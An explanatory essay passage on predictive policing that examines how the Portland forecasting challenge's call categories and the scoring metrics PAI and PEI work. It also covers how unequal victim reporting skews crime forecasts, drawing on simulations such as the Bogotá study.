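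Priority measures the urgency of a call rather than the seriousness of the crime. A car theft can cost the owner thousands of dollars and still get one of the lowest priority levels because the thief is long gone. A rape that the victim reports a week later could likewise rank below a fight outside a bar.

Selecting urgent calls also changes which burglaries a forecaster sees. Someone can report a burglary in progress only if they notice it at the time. Two streets with the same number of burglaries may therefore have different numbers of urgent burglary calls if neighbors are usually home during the day on one street and at work on the other.

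### Callers who exaggerate

Some callers make an incident sound more urgent because they know urgent calls get a faster response. Police Magazine gives the example of a caller who reports a group of kids on the corner "with guns" because the police would respond more slowly if the caller didn't mention guns. Police in Manteca, California, have warned residents not to imply that someone has a gun just to move up the queue, according to the Manteca Bulletin.

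Callers may exaggerate more often in places with real crime problems. *Responses to the Problem of Misuse and Abuse of 911*, part of a Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guide (Sampson, 2004), notes that people who live or work near open-air drug or prostitution markets sometimes exaggerate out of fear and frustration, believing that only a quick response will help. If they report a gun, the call is weak evidence that there was one, but it may still be a fair sign of trouble.

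None of these sources estimates how many callers exaggerate, but a department could get a rough idea from its own records. *Understanding Your Local Problem*, the analysis chapter of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide, suggests checking what percentage of "shots fired" calls turn out to be assaults without a firearm. That percentage would include honest mistakes, though, and miss cases in which the group had left before an officer arrived.

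Even a little exaggeration can matter if the forecaster selects calls by priority. If a caller invents a gun, the call may be recorded as a disturbance with a weapon, which the forecaster keeps, instead of an ordinary disturbance, which it discards. A cautious call-taker can have the same effect even if no one lies.

### What counted as a crime in the Portland challenge

The largest known comparison of crime forecasting methods, the National Institute of Justice's *Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, used calls from Portland. It offered up to $1.2 million in 2017 for forecasts of where people would call the police. Contestants received 958,499 records of calls from March 2012 onward, according to *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods* (Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, 2018). They could forecast four categories (burglary, street crime,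 theft of auto and all calls) over five periods of one week to three months, all beginning on March 1, 2017.

The table shows which call types the institute put in each category. The last column, taken from Mohler and Porter's *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, gives the number of calls in the three months of scoring.

| Category | Call types included | Call types removed on February 8, 2017 | Calls, March to May 2017 |
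|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | Burglary (priority); prowler | Burglary | 268 |
| Street crime | Assault, disturbance, robbery and threat (each either priority or with weapon); shooting and stabbing (each with weapon); shots fired; gang related; vice | Assault; disturbance; shooting; a code listed as "TAB", probably a misprint for stabbing | 8,480 |
| Theft of auto | Vehicle stolen (priority); vehicle recovered; "rolling stolen" | Vehicle stolen | 805 |
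| All calls | All of the above, plus other calls not excluded from the data | None | 55,744 |

Thirteen of the 18 codes in the three crime categories end in P or W, the suffixes for "priority" and "with weapon". The original list included the plain codes for burglary, assault, disturbance, shooting and vehicle theft, but the institute removed them and added the two codes for threats two weeks before it began accepting entries. The revision may have corrected a mistake in the published list without changing the data. Either way, the final rules counted a call as a burglary only if it had a priority code.

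Suppose residents of one block report 10 burglaries, five of them in progress, while residents of another report 20, all discovered the next morning. If only burglaries in progress get the priority code, the first block has five burglaries in the data and the second has none. The 2017 codes may not have worked exactly this way, since the city's current explanation describes numbered levels, not suffixes. But any rule that favors urgent burglaries will skew the data in this way to some extent.

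The car theft category has a different problem. Officers patrolling to prevent theft need to know where cars are stolen, which is what owners report when they find their cars missing. A "vehicle recovered" call usually shows where the car turned up, and "rolling stolen" presumably means that someone saw the stolen car on the road. Without the plain code for stolen vehicles, the category may have reflected where stolen cars ended up more than where they were stolen. The institute's list doesn't show how many calls each code contributed, so it is unclear how serious this was.

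The "street crime" category is also broader than its name suggests. It had about 92 calls a day, and Portland is unlikely to have had close to that many shootings, stabbings, robberies and serious assaults. Priority disturbances and threats probably made up a large part of the total. The category therefore measures urgent trouble in general, much of which may not have been serious crime, or crime at all.

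Together, the three crime categories contained 17 percent of the calls in the scoring period but accounted for 90 of the 120 prizes and up to $900,000 of the prize money. The "all calls" category also included the other 83 percent, presumably including the burglaries and assaults with plain codes. Because it combined every type of call, a forecast for that category couldn't show where ordinary burglaries were likely.

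Some serious crimes were missing even from "all calls". The institute excluded rape, other sex offenses, domestic disturbances and violence, stalking, kidnapping, arson and juvenile offenses, along with suicides, missing persons and several other call types. Privacy is the most likely reason for most of these exclusions, because anyone could download the dates and coordinates of the remaining calls. The institute also removed 12 addresses, mostly police stations and hospitals. People at such places often report crimes that happened elsewhere, so including these addresses would have created false hot spots.

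### How the institute scored the forecasts

Each contestant divided Portland into small cells and marked some as hot spots. The marked cells had to cover between 0.25 and 0.75 of the city's roughly 148 square miles. Contestants submitted their maps by February 28, before the calls they were forecasting had happened, so nobody could fit a model to those calls.

The main measure was the *Prediction Accuracy Index* (PAI):

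PAI = (n / N) / (a / A),

where n is the number of recorded calls in the forecast area, N is the number in the whole city, a is the size of the forecast area and A is the size of the city. A PAI of 1 means that the forecast area had no more calls per square mile than the city as a whole. If a forecast covers 0.4 percent of the city and catches 10 percent of the calls, its PAI is 10 / 0.4 = 25. Catching twice as many calls in the same area would double the score, as would catching the same number in half the area.

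A second measure, the *Prediction Efficiency Index* (PEI), compares the forecast with the best one possible:

PEI = n / n*,

where n* is the largest number of calls that any choice of cells with the same total area could have caught. A perfect forecast scores 1.

The institute awarded prizes for both the PEI and the PAI, which favor different strategies. Adding a fairly promising cell to a forecast may capture another call and raise the PEI, but the extra area can lower the PAI.

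Both measures use the same call codes as the training data. A forecast would gain nothing in the burglary category for marking a block with many overnight burglaries, and would lose nothing for missing it. The same was true of domestic violence. The competition therefore fairly tested who could best predict certain kinds of calls, but not whether those calls were a good guide to crime.

### What the winning entries did

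Mohler and Porter entered as team PASDA and won nine of the 20 PAI prizes for large businesses. (Mohler was also affiliated with PredPol, the forecasting company.) They used the smallest cells allowed and counted each cell's past calls by type, separately for recent months, earlier periods and previous springs. One of their two models, a random forest, averages many decision trees to predict the number of calls in each cell. The other estimates the probability that a cell will have enough calls to be a hot spot, giving older calls less weight. They also shifted and rotated the grid, and changed the shape of its cells, to find the version with the highest PAI.

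For each category, the table shows the longest forecast for which Mohler and Porter report their submitted model's results. Every forecast covered about 0.17 percent of the city.

| Category | Period | Calls caught | Calls in the city | Share caught | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 month | 4 | 93 | 4% | 25 |
| Theft of auto | 2 months | 41 | 543 | 8% | 45 |
| Street crime | 3 months | 1,253 | 8,480 | 15% | 87 |
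| All calls | 3 months | 5,570 | 55,744 | 10% | 59 |

The street crime result is impressive because a quarter of a square mile produced 15 percent of the city's calls in that category. The burglary forecast has a respectable PAI of 25, but officers who followed it perfectly would have been watching the right cells for only four burglary calls in a month.

With so few burglaries, luck also has a large effect on the scores. Portland had 41 burglary calls in the first two weeks of March. One of the team's models caught two of them and scored 28.7. The other, which the team had submitted, caught one and scored about half as much.

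*Analysis and Prediction of Call For Service Data* (Koontz, 2017) describes a much simpler entry that also won a burglary prize. Koontz smoothed the locations of the previous year's calls into a density map and marked the highest points. The entry tied with seven others for the one-week burglary PEI among small teams. In an earlier test on car thefts from January 2017, the forecast area contained four of the 287 thefts, and the PAI was 2.8. When Koontz reduced the area to the minimum, it contained none.

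Flaxman and colleagues also won nine large-business prizes, seven of them for PEI. Their model combined maps of past calls with a smooth statistical surface. They tested many combinations of settings, including the size, shape and rotation of the cells. For one-week forecasts of burglary, 44 percent of these combinations scored zero. The full model did better than a standard density map in 90 percent of the forecasts, with the largest gains for rare crimes over short periods, but the density map did better on burglary over two and three months.

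For all calls, the best PEI from any contestant was nearly 0.9 over one week and reached 0.97 over longer periods. For rare crimes over short periods, Flaxman and colleagues' own scores were only low double-digit percentages. Forecasters can therefore predict almost perfectly where ordinary calls will be most frequent, but burglary, one of the crimes departments most want to prevent, remains difficult to predict.

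Hunt (2018), in *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, reports that none of the 62 algorithms did well across all categories and periods. He says burglary is hard to forecast because it is less likely to recur soon at or near the same place, so a model needs more data. Flaxman and colleagues leave open whether more data would help, because longer forecast periods did little to improve burglary scores. The choice of codes may have made the problem worse, because removing the plain burglary code left fewer events to learn from and may have excluded some calls about burglaries near those that remained.

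PAI scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how the forecaster draws the map. Hunt found that smaller cells and smaller forecast areas tended to produce a higher PAI, but not a higher PEI. In a test by Mohler and Porter, rotating the grid raised the random forest's score for burglary from 13.6 to 18.1. A vendor could report a better PAI after changing the cells, without forecasting crime any better.

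### Is it reasonable to keep mostly urgent calls?

A police department has good reason to forecast serious crimes separately. A shooting does far more harm than a loud party, but a model trained on all calls will mostly learn where people make routine ones. The Portland results show how easy it would be to build a very accurate forecast from all calls, but that forecast might only send officers to places where people report noise.

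Another argument for using serious crimes in forecasts is that people report them more completely, which leaves less room for reporting rates to differ between neighborhoods. If residents of one neighborhood report 85 percent of a crime and residents of another report 55 percent, the first will appear to have about one and a half times as much of it when the true numbers are equal. If they report 40 and 10 percent, also a 30-point gap, the first will appear to have four times as much. This argument works for aggravated assault, which people usually report, but it is much weaker for burglary and rape. It also covers only whether the police hear about a crime, not whether the resulting call gets a priority code.

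Privacy justifies leaving sensitive calls out of a public dataset, because a neighbor might use exact coordinates to work out who had reported a rape or a violent partner. But the police already hold these records, so privacy doesn't justify leaving them out of a department's own model. Even a public dataset could include such calls as totals for larger areas, although these would be less useful for choosing individual blocks.

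The main drawback of keeping only urgent calls is that the forecast leaves out crimes outside the chosen codes, however common or harmful they are. For some of these crimes, the omission may hardly matter to patrol, since a police car on the street probably does little to stop violence between partners inside an apartment. But it matters if commanders also use the forecast to decide how many officers or victim advocates a district needs. A district with many domestic assaults and overnight car thefts could appear to have less crime than one with frequent fights outside bars.

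Discarding minor calls can also worsen forecasts of serious crime. In Mohler and Porter's random forest for burglary, past counts of calls outside the three crime categories had about half of the total importance, compared with about 7 percent for past burglaries. These scores probably exaggerate the difference, because they tend to be higher for counts that vary a lot, and the team's other model relied more on past burglaries. Still, the result suggests that ordinary calls help predict where burglary calls will come from. The excluded domestic disturbances might have helped too, since private conflict predicted crime better than public disorder did in the Boston study.

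A forecaster can use minor calls as inputs while predicting only serious crimes. This would recover some of the lost information, but the model still wouldn't predict the hidden crimes, and its forecasts would depend more on who calls about small problems.

A more accurate label would also help. Flaxman and colleagues note that people often confuse forecasting crime with forecasting crimes reported to the police. The Portland data were narrower than even reported crime, so the burglary map showed where people were likely to make priority calls about burglars and prowlers. An officer who knew that would be less likely to assume that the unmarked blocks were safe.

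## What does a model learn when some places report more than others?

Suppose area A has 100 burglaries a year and its residents report 30 percent of them, while area B has 60 burglaries and its residents report 60 percent. The police will know of 30 burglaries in A and 36 in B. A model trained on those records will rank B first, even though A has two thirds more burglaries.

The model's ranking matches its data. If nothing changes, B will produce more burglary reports next year too, so a test against later reports will seem to confirm the ranking. More careful call-taking wouldn't help, because every record in this example is already accurate.

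### Crime and reporting appear only as a product

Let λ (lambda) be the expected number of crimes in an area over a given period, and r the area's reporting rate. On average, the police record rλ crimes. In the simplest model of crime counts, no other feature of the data, such as how much the count varies from month to month, reveals λ and r separately.

That model assumes that crimes happen independently at a steady average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and that residents report each crime with probability r. To find the chance of exactly x reports, we add up the chances over every possible number of crimes n:

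P(x) = Σₙ [e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!] × [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] rˣ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ˣ = e^(−rλ) (rλ)ˣ / x!

The first bracket is the chance that n crimes happen, and the rest is the chance that residents report x of them. The result is another Poisson distribution, in which λ and r appear only as a product. Areas averaging 40 crimes with 90 percent reported, 60 crimes with 60 percent reported, and 120 crimes with 30 percent reported would all average 36 records, with the same variation around that average. More years of data would give a more precise estimate of the 36 but wouldn't show which crime rate and reporting rate produced it.

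Reports of sexual assault at US colleges illustrate the problem. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) analyzed annual figures from nearly 2,000 institutions. Reported assaults rose by almost 50 percent between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. That could mean more assaults or a greater willingness to report them. The count was zero in 42 percent of the annual records, including some from schools with as many as 36,000 students.

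Bradshaw and Blei choose between the explanations by using outside estimates of both the assault rate and the reporting rate, based on national crime statistics. They cite an earlier result that, without such information, the expected number of true crimes can be infinite under some common assumptions meant to express ignorance. This happens because the data can't rule out very low reporting rates, each of which implies a huge number of unreported crimes.

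### When the ranking reverses

Area A has more crime than area B but fewer records when

1 < λ_A / λ_B < r_B / r_A.

The order reverses when the gap in reporting is larger than the gap in crime. In the burglary example, A has 1.67 times as many burglaries as B, but B's reporting rate is twice A's, so the records put B first. If A had 130 burglaries instead of 100, it would have 2.17 times as many as B, and the records would put A first, with 39 to B's 36.

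If both areas report at the same rate, r_B / r_A equals 1 and the expected counts cannot reverse the ranking. At 30 percent reporting, they are 30 and 18. But a low shared rate makes it more likely that chance will reverse the ranking in a given year. Under the Poisson model, B would record more burglaries than A in about 4 percent of years at 30 percent reporting, and in fewer than one year in a thousand if residents reported every burglary.

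The condition also shows when differences in reporting can't reverse a comparison between areas. If an analyst knows that no area's reporting rate is more than twice another's, they can conclude that an area with more than twice as many expected records as another has more crime. Differences in reporting therefore matter most for areas with similar counts, including those just above and below the cut-off for extra patrols.

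Researchers often leave differences in reporting out of their simulations. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) assumes that incidents reported by the public match the true crime rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, gives every neighborhood the same reporting probability and lists this among its limitations. These assumptions make other effects easier to study, but they mean the simulations can't show how victims' decisions to call might change the ranking.

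### Why more information about each area may not help

Forecasters can add data on income, housing or age, but these don't necessarily show why an area has few records. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) points out that criminologists face this problem when they use police data to explain crime through factors such as unemployment or home foreclosures. Suppose recorded burglary is 20 percent lower in neighborhoods with many renters. Renters may suffer fewer burglaries, or they may report fewer because they have no insurance. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) states more generally that its statistical model can't determine by itself whether a variable affects the events or the reporting.

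An analyst can sometimes separate the number of incidents from the chance that someone reports one by assuming that the two follow curves of different shapes. Ecologists do this when they map animals from volunteers' sightings, which depend on both the number of animals and the chance that someone sees and records one. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (Mottier, Lang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can work. A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so the curve for the chance of a sighting has to flatten near the top, while the curve for animal numbers can keep rising. If the chance of a sighting varies enough between places, that difference in shape can in theory reveal both quantities.

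At low probabilities, however, the two curves have nearly the same shape, and the method fails. In simulations by Mottier and colleagues where the chance of a sighting never exceeded 35 percent, some estimates of the overall levels were off by more than 100 percent when the model treated each year separately. Assuming that the years were similar improved the results, but the overall levels remained the hardest part to estimate.

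For crime, this means the method would work worst for the offenses with the most missing data. People in the US report about 75 percent of vehicle thefts but only 25 percent of other thefts, so the data on other thefts would be harder to correct. The analyst would also have to decide in advance which variables affect reporting. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024), for example, uses poverty and unemployment to estimate the reporting rate for property crime. Recorded crime is the only check on the network's estimates, so how it separates crime from reporting depends heavily on the variables chosen.

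### How a self-exciting model works

The Poisson model assumes that crimes don't influence one another, but one burglary often leads to more. A burglar may return to the same house or try the one next door. A *self-exciting point process*, the kind of model behind PredPol, allows for this by letting each crime temporarily raise the expected rate of further crimes. For a single location, the rate at time t is

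λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers every earlier crime i, which happened at time tᵢ. The background rate μ (mu) is the steady part, which reflects whatever makes a place chronically risky. Each crime adds θω to the rate at once, and the addition then fades at a speed set by ω (omega). The triggering strength θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. If θ is 0.6, then 60 percent of crimes in the long run are follow-ons and 40 percent are background crimes.

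For a whole city, the background rate varies by location, and a crime's effect fades with distance as well as time. To make a forecast, the software adds up the expected rate within each grid cell and marks the cells with the highest totals as hot spots.

The data don't show which crimes triggered others, so the software estimates this. It starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω and uses it to calculate the probability that each crime was a background crime or a follow-on. It then adjusts the guess to fit those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

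Suppose a block has a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.2, so the effect of a burglary fades over about five days. A burglary two days ago adds 0.5 × 0.2 × e^(−0.4), or about 0.067, which brings today's rate to 0.117. If another burglary happens today, the model gives a 57 percent chance that the earlier one triggered it. But if nobody reported the earlier burglary, the model will set today's rate at 0.05, less than half of what it would have been with the report, and treat the new burglary as background.

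### What missing crimes do to the two parts

Seismologists have the same difficulty with earthquakes too small for their instruments to detect. *Apparent Clustering and Apparent Background Earthquakes Biased by Undetected Seismicity* (Sornette and Werner, 2005) shows that missing events make triggering look weaker and background events look more common. When an undetected earthquake triggers a larger one, the larger one seems to have no cause. In one catalog, 55 percent of events appeared to be aftershocks, but Sornette and Werner estimate that the true share was about 75 percent.

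The same reasoning applies to crime. The table starts with 100 crimes, 60 of them follow-ons, and assumes that residents report them at random.

| | All crimes in the data | 80% reported | 30% reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the data | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Background crimes | 40 | 32 | 12 |
| Follow-ons whose direct trigger is in the data | 60 | 38 | 5 |
| Follow-ons whose direct trigger is missing | 0 | 10 | 13 |

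If the model treated every follow-on crime whose trigger went unreported as background, the background share would rise from 40 percent to about 82 percent at the lowest reporting rate. The actual distortion is probably smaller. Suppose one burglary triggers a second, which triggers a third, and nobody reports the second. The model may still link the third to the first, but with a longer delay. It would then underestimate both how strongly and how quickly one burglary triggers another.

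The split between background and triggering mainly affects when the model raises its forecast. A model that underestimates triggering reacts too little to a new burglary and relies too much on an area's long-run record. Whether an area ranks high still depends on its total number of records, and therefore on rλ.

### Brantingham's test of biased records

*The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (Brantingham, 2018) tested how errors in the data affect a predictive policing model. Brantingham, an anthropologist and a co-founder of PredPol, focused mainly on bias among officers. An officer who takes a victim less seriously because of race might record a burglary as vandalism, which removes it from the burglary data. An officer biased against a suspect might record a more serious crime than the one that took place. Because the police learn of most crimes from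 the public, Brantingham expects the first error to be more common, which would lead to too little policing. Victims who don't report a crime have the same effect on the data.

The simulation covered one location with μ = 0.5 crimes a day, θ = 0.6 and ω = 5. Brantingham generated five sets of about 600 crimes and fitted the model to each, to see how much the estimates varied by chance. He then randomly removed between 2 and 20 percent of the crimes from a set of 620 and refitted the model, repeating this five times for each percentage.

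The estimated background rate fell steadily as he removed more crimes. Triggering strength rose slightly when he removed 2 to 5 percent and fell when he removed more. With one exception, the average estimates stayed within the normal range of variation (one standard deviation across the five original sets) until he had removed nearly 20 percent of the crimes. Adding crimes had a clearer effect, raising the background rate and weakening the apparent triggering. These changes became noticeable once he had added more than about 5 percent.

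The falling background rate is compatible with the earthquake result, although they seem to conflict. With 20 percent of crimes missing, the table shows 32 true background crimes instead of 40, plus 10 follow-ons with missing triggers. The estimated background rate will still fall if the model links at least three of those 10 to other crimes in the same cluster. That is plausible because follow-ons in this simulation came an average of only five hours after their trigger.

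Brantingham concludes that losing fewer than about 20 percent of crimes would be hard to distinguish from natural variation. But an error that is hard to detect can still do harm. A steady loss of 15 percent lowers the same area's forecast every day, whereas the effects of random variation shift from area to area. Brantingham notes that a small bias could push a location from 20th place to 21st when only 20 places receive patrols.

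The losses he tested are also small compared with actual non-reporting, since more than half of US burglaries are never reported to the police. The simulation has only one location, so it can't show what happens when residents of one area report crime more often than residents of another.

### The Bogotá simulation

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied this question in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using survey data from Bogotá, Colombia, one of the few cities with the necessary data. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people across the city's 19 urban districts, asking whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who said they had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 percent across districts, and the share of victims who reported the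 crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

The survey figures alone show that differences in reporting can reverse the order of districts. Usaquén, a wealthy district, had the highest share of victims, at 18 percent, but only 13 percent of them went to the police. That gives it 2.3 reporting victims per 100 residents, which ranks 14th among the 19 districts. Usme had half Usaquén's share of victims but ranks seventh because it had one of the two highest reporting rates.

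A forecast needs the times and places of individual crimes, which the survey doesn't provide, so Akpinar and colleagues simulated them. They first generated possible crimes from a self-exciting process with 14 centers spread across the city. They then randomly kept enough in each district to match its share of victims and its population, which they divided by 40 to save computing time. From this complete set of "true" crimes, they created the police data by keeping each crime with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate.

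The simulation ran for 2,190 days, or six years. The researchers discarded the first 500 days, trained a self-exciting model on the next 1,500 and made forecasts for 189 more, adding each day's new records before the next forecast. They divided the map into cells of one square kilometer and marked the 50 with the highest forecasts as hot spots, which covered about 5.7 percent of the city. They repeated everything 50 times with new simulated crimes.

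Because they knew the process that generated the crimes, they could compare each forecast with the 50 cells where the true expected crime rate was highest, which no police department can do.

A model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. A model trained only on reported crimes predicted, on average, 20.4 percent of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1 percent in Kennedy, a large working-class district. Kennedy therefore got 3.3 hot spots too many each day. Since the total was always 50, every extra hot spot in one district meant one fewer somewhere else.

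| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Reporting victims per 100 residents | Predicted hot spots compared with the true number | Lowest true crime rate in a chosen cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3 | 20.4% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 1.8 | Too few | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 4.5 | Too many | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6 | 126.1% | 0.27 |

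The last column shows how much crime a cell needed before the model chose it, in expected crimes per day for the scaled-down population. For each day, the researchers found the chosen cell with the least true crime in each district, then averaged the results. With complete data, the figure was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. With reported crimes only, it was 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe, 2.7 times the 0.27 in Kennedy.

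Reporting rates alone would suggest a ratio smaller than 2.7, since Kennedy's rate is only 1.9 times that of Rafael Uribe Uribe. Part of the difference may come from using the lowest value in each district. If the model chooses many cells in Kennedy, one of them is more likely to have very little crime. The thresholds also don't follow reporting rates exactly, since Usaquén has the lowest rate but not the highest threshold. The 2.7 therefore suggests a large distortion but doesn't precisely measure the effect of reporting.

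### A simpler model has the same problem

In the Bogotá simulation, Akpinar and colleagues found similar distortions when they trained a different model, a moving average, on reported crimes. This model predicts crime in each cell from that cell's past daily counts and gives recent days more weight. When trained on all crimes, it performed about as well as the self-exciting model. In an earlier field experiment in Pittsburgh, a model of this kind captured more crime on average than more complex ones.

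The rλ result predicts this. Both methods forecast crime from recent local records, so both forecast little crime where residents report little. The comparison is still a limited test because the two models are very similar. A burglary in the simulation usually triggered others within the same square kilometer, so both models based each cell's forecast mostly on that cell's own recent crimes.

Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, used nearly the same Bogotá setup to examine the model's parameters. ("Hawkes process" is another name for a self-exciting process.) They simulated crimes with known parameter values and fitted the model to only the reported ones. The estimated background parameter was about 4.5, while the true value was 100. Triggering also looked weaker, slower and more spread out. By their formula,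 each crime directly set off about 0.94 others in the true process but only about 0.27 in the fitted one, and the effect seemed to fade over 25 days instead of five. This pattern would appear if the model linked crimes directly across longer delays because the crimes connecting them were missing.

These errors have a cause besides non-reporting. As in the original study, the researchers removed crimes twice, first to match the survey's number of victims and then to imitate non-reporting. The first removal alone would have broken up many clusters.

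Das and colleagues also prove that clustering could in principle help separate crime from reporting. If each crime sets off the same number of others everywhere, clusters with more gaps suggest a lower reporting rate. Under this and other assumptions about the model's form, researchers could use the data to determine how reporting rates compare between places, but not their overall level. However, the proof assumes that the crimes that set off others are known, and the police don't know about the unreported ones. If the number of crimes set off also varies between neighborhoods, an area with weak clustering could have low reporting or few repeat crimes, and researchers couldn't tell which from the data.

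### Why dividing by the reporting rate was not enough

If the analyst knows the reporting rates, an obvious remedy is to divide each forecast by the local rate. In the opening example, 30 / 0.3 = 100 and 36 / 0.6 = 60, which restores the true order. Akpinar and colleagues tried this, dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate.

The correction largely fixed the number of hot spots in each district, but it didn't reliably identify the right cells. In Usaquén, the corrected model chose cells with less true crime than the model trained on complete data would have accepted. In Engativá, the corrected threshold appeared to be further from the complete-data threshold than the uncorrected one was.

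Dividing a district's forecasts by its reporting rate raises them all by the same factor, so it can't change how its cells rank. That ranking depends partly on luck. Suppose two cells in Usaquén each had 10 recent crimes, and victims report each crime with a probability of 13 percent. One cell may have three reports and the other none. (Each cell has about a 25 percent chance of no reports.) Dividing by 0.13 turns the three reports into an estimate of 23 crimes but leaves the other cell's estimate at zero. The first cell may become a hot spot although both had the same amount of crime.

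Dividing the reported count by the reporting rate r gives the right answer on average but doesn't remove the noise. Under the Poisson model, the variance of the corrected count is λ / r, so at a reporting rate of 13 percent it is almost eight times what it would be with complete data. Choosing only the highest cells adds to the error, because it favors cells that had many reports by chance.

Akpinar and colleagues argue that a full correction would need a reporting rate for every cell, which would require surveys in hundreds of small areas. In their simulation, though, every crime in a district had the same chance of being reported, so a survey of each cell's underlying rate would only have found the district rate again. The correction lacked the share of crimes that residents actually reported in each cell, which varied by chance. In a real city, underlying rates probably differ within districts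 as well, so a district-wide correction would miss both those differences and the chance variation.

### How far the Bogotá result applies

The simulation shows that differences in reporting can seriously distort a forecast even when officers record every reported crime correctly and the model closely resembles the process that generated the data. It doesn't show how large the distortion is in a US city. Reporting rates are generally higher in the US than in Bogotá, but the distortion depends on how they vary between neighborhoods, which the national survey can't measure.

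Even Bogotá's reporting rates are uncertain. If the survey divided its participants evenly, each district had about 530, including about 65 victims. With so few victims, the survey can estimate a typical reporting rate only to within about 10 percentage points, so some of the spread between 13 and 33 percent may be sampling noise. If the true rates are closer together, the simulation overstates the distortion in Bogotá, but its account of the effects of unequal rates would still hold.

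The mix of crimes may also affect a district's reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues gave every crime in a district the same chance of being reported, whatever its type. They suggest that Usaquén's low rate may partly reflect its larger share of burglary and theft, which victims might consider less serious. If so, differences in reporting would distort a model less if it forecast each type of crime separately, as SoundThinking says its product does. Suppose residents of every district report 20 percent of thefts and 60 percent of robberies. Districts where theft is a larger share of crime will have lower overall reporting rates, but separate maps of theft and robbery will both rank the districts correctly.

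Two other simplifications are harder to assess. The Bogotá survey, like the US survey, records where victims live, but the simulation applies each district's survey rates to crimes committed there. The simulated patrols also have no effect on crime or reporting. Real patrols may deter crime where they go, which would reduce the error in some districts and increase it in others.

### Under-protection and excess patrols

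When a forecast misses crime in a low-reporting area, residents there lose whatever protection patrols would have given them. If a patrol prevents 10 percent of burglaries wherever it goes, then in the opening example it would prevent 10 in area A but only six in area B. Police who follow the forecast send the patrol to B, so four more burglaries occur than if it had gone to A.

This loss would not appear in police records. If reporting rates stay the same, patrolling A would reduce its recorded burglaries from 30 to 27, while patrolling B would reduce B's from 36 to about 32. A department that judged the patrols by recorded crime would conclude B was the better choice. The Prediction Accuracy Index has the same weakness. If the two areas were the same size, it would give a higher score to a forecast that chose B than to one that chose A.

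B's residents get more protection from burglary, which some may welcome, but they also have more contact with officers than the amount of crime justifies. How much harm this does depends on what the officers do. A police car parked on the corner for 15 minutes may bother nobody, while repeated stops and searches can burden people who have done nothing wrong. Adding the officers' own records to the model may also start a feedback loop.

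These harms don't necessarily fall along lines of wealth or race. In Bogotá, the model missed most of the hot spots in wealthy Usaquén and predicted too many in districts including middle-class Antonio Nariño and working-class Puente Aranda. Akpinar and colleagues found no simple relationship between a district's wealth and the error in its forecast. US studies have found no consistent link between neighborhood disadvantage and reporting, so the districts harmed in one city may be quite unlike those harmed in another.

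People can have many reasons for not reporting crimes, and a forecast based on crime reports treats them all as a lack of crime. Some people consider a stolen package too trivial to report, or would rather settle a dispute without the police. Sending fewer patrols to places where people don't call may respect their wishes. This is much less plausible for a victim who fears deportation or retaliation, and who may want protection but think that calling is too dangerous.

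## Do resident reports avoid the feedback loop that arrest data create?

A model trained on drug arrests can keep sending police to the same streets, because officers mostly find drugs where they look for them. Burglary reports mostly come from victims, so parking a patrol car nearby doesn't create more of them. Companies that sell forecasting software have defended it on these grounds. They are mostly right that victim reports avoid the loop, but forecasts based on those reports can still be wrong about where crime happens. Police departments have also sometimes included officers' own records in the data.

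### The argument for victims' reports

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that the company uses "crime data as reported to the police by the victims themselves." He had earlier said that PredPol didn't predict drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced" in different neighborhoods, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*.

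Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler give a fuller version of this argument in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests* (2018). Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The three researchers say that most place-based algorithms use data on crimes reported mainly by the public, such as robbery, burglary and assault. They accept that a feedback loop may still be possible, but say it would lead toward places "where citizens are placing calls for service".

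The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because patrols can add to the data only if officers record incidents themselves or their presence changes how often residents call. If a company leaves out officers' records and patrols hardly affect calling, sending police to a block won't raise the block's next forecast. It may even lower the forecast, since a patrol that deters burglary leaves fewer burglaries to report.

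HunchLab's creator, Robert Cheetham, told The Markup that the company tried to avoid a vicious cycle by evening out the number of predictions each neighborhood received. That defense relied less on the source of the data. SoundThinking, which later bought HunchLab, does make an argument about data, criticizing other predictive policing products for using low-level crimes "subject to enforcement bias", such as drug arrests and disorderly conduct.

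### The Oakland simulation

The companies were partly answering a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Lum summarizes it in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, to see where it would have sent officers. They compared those places with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and census data.

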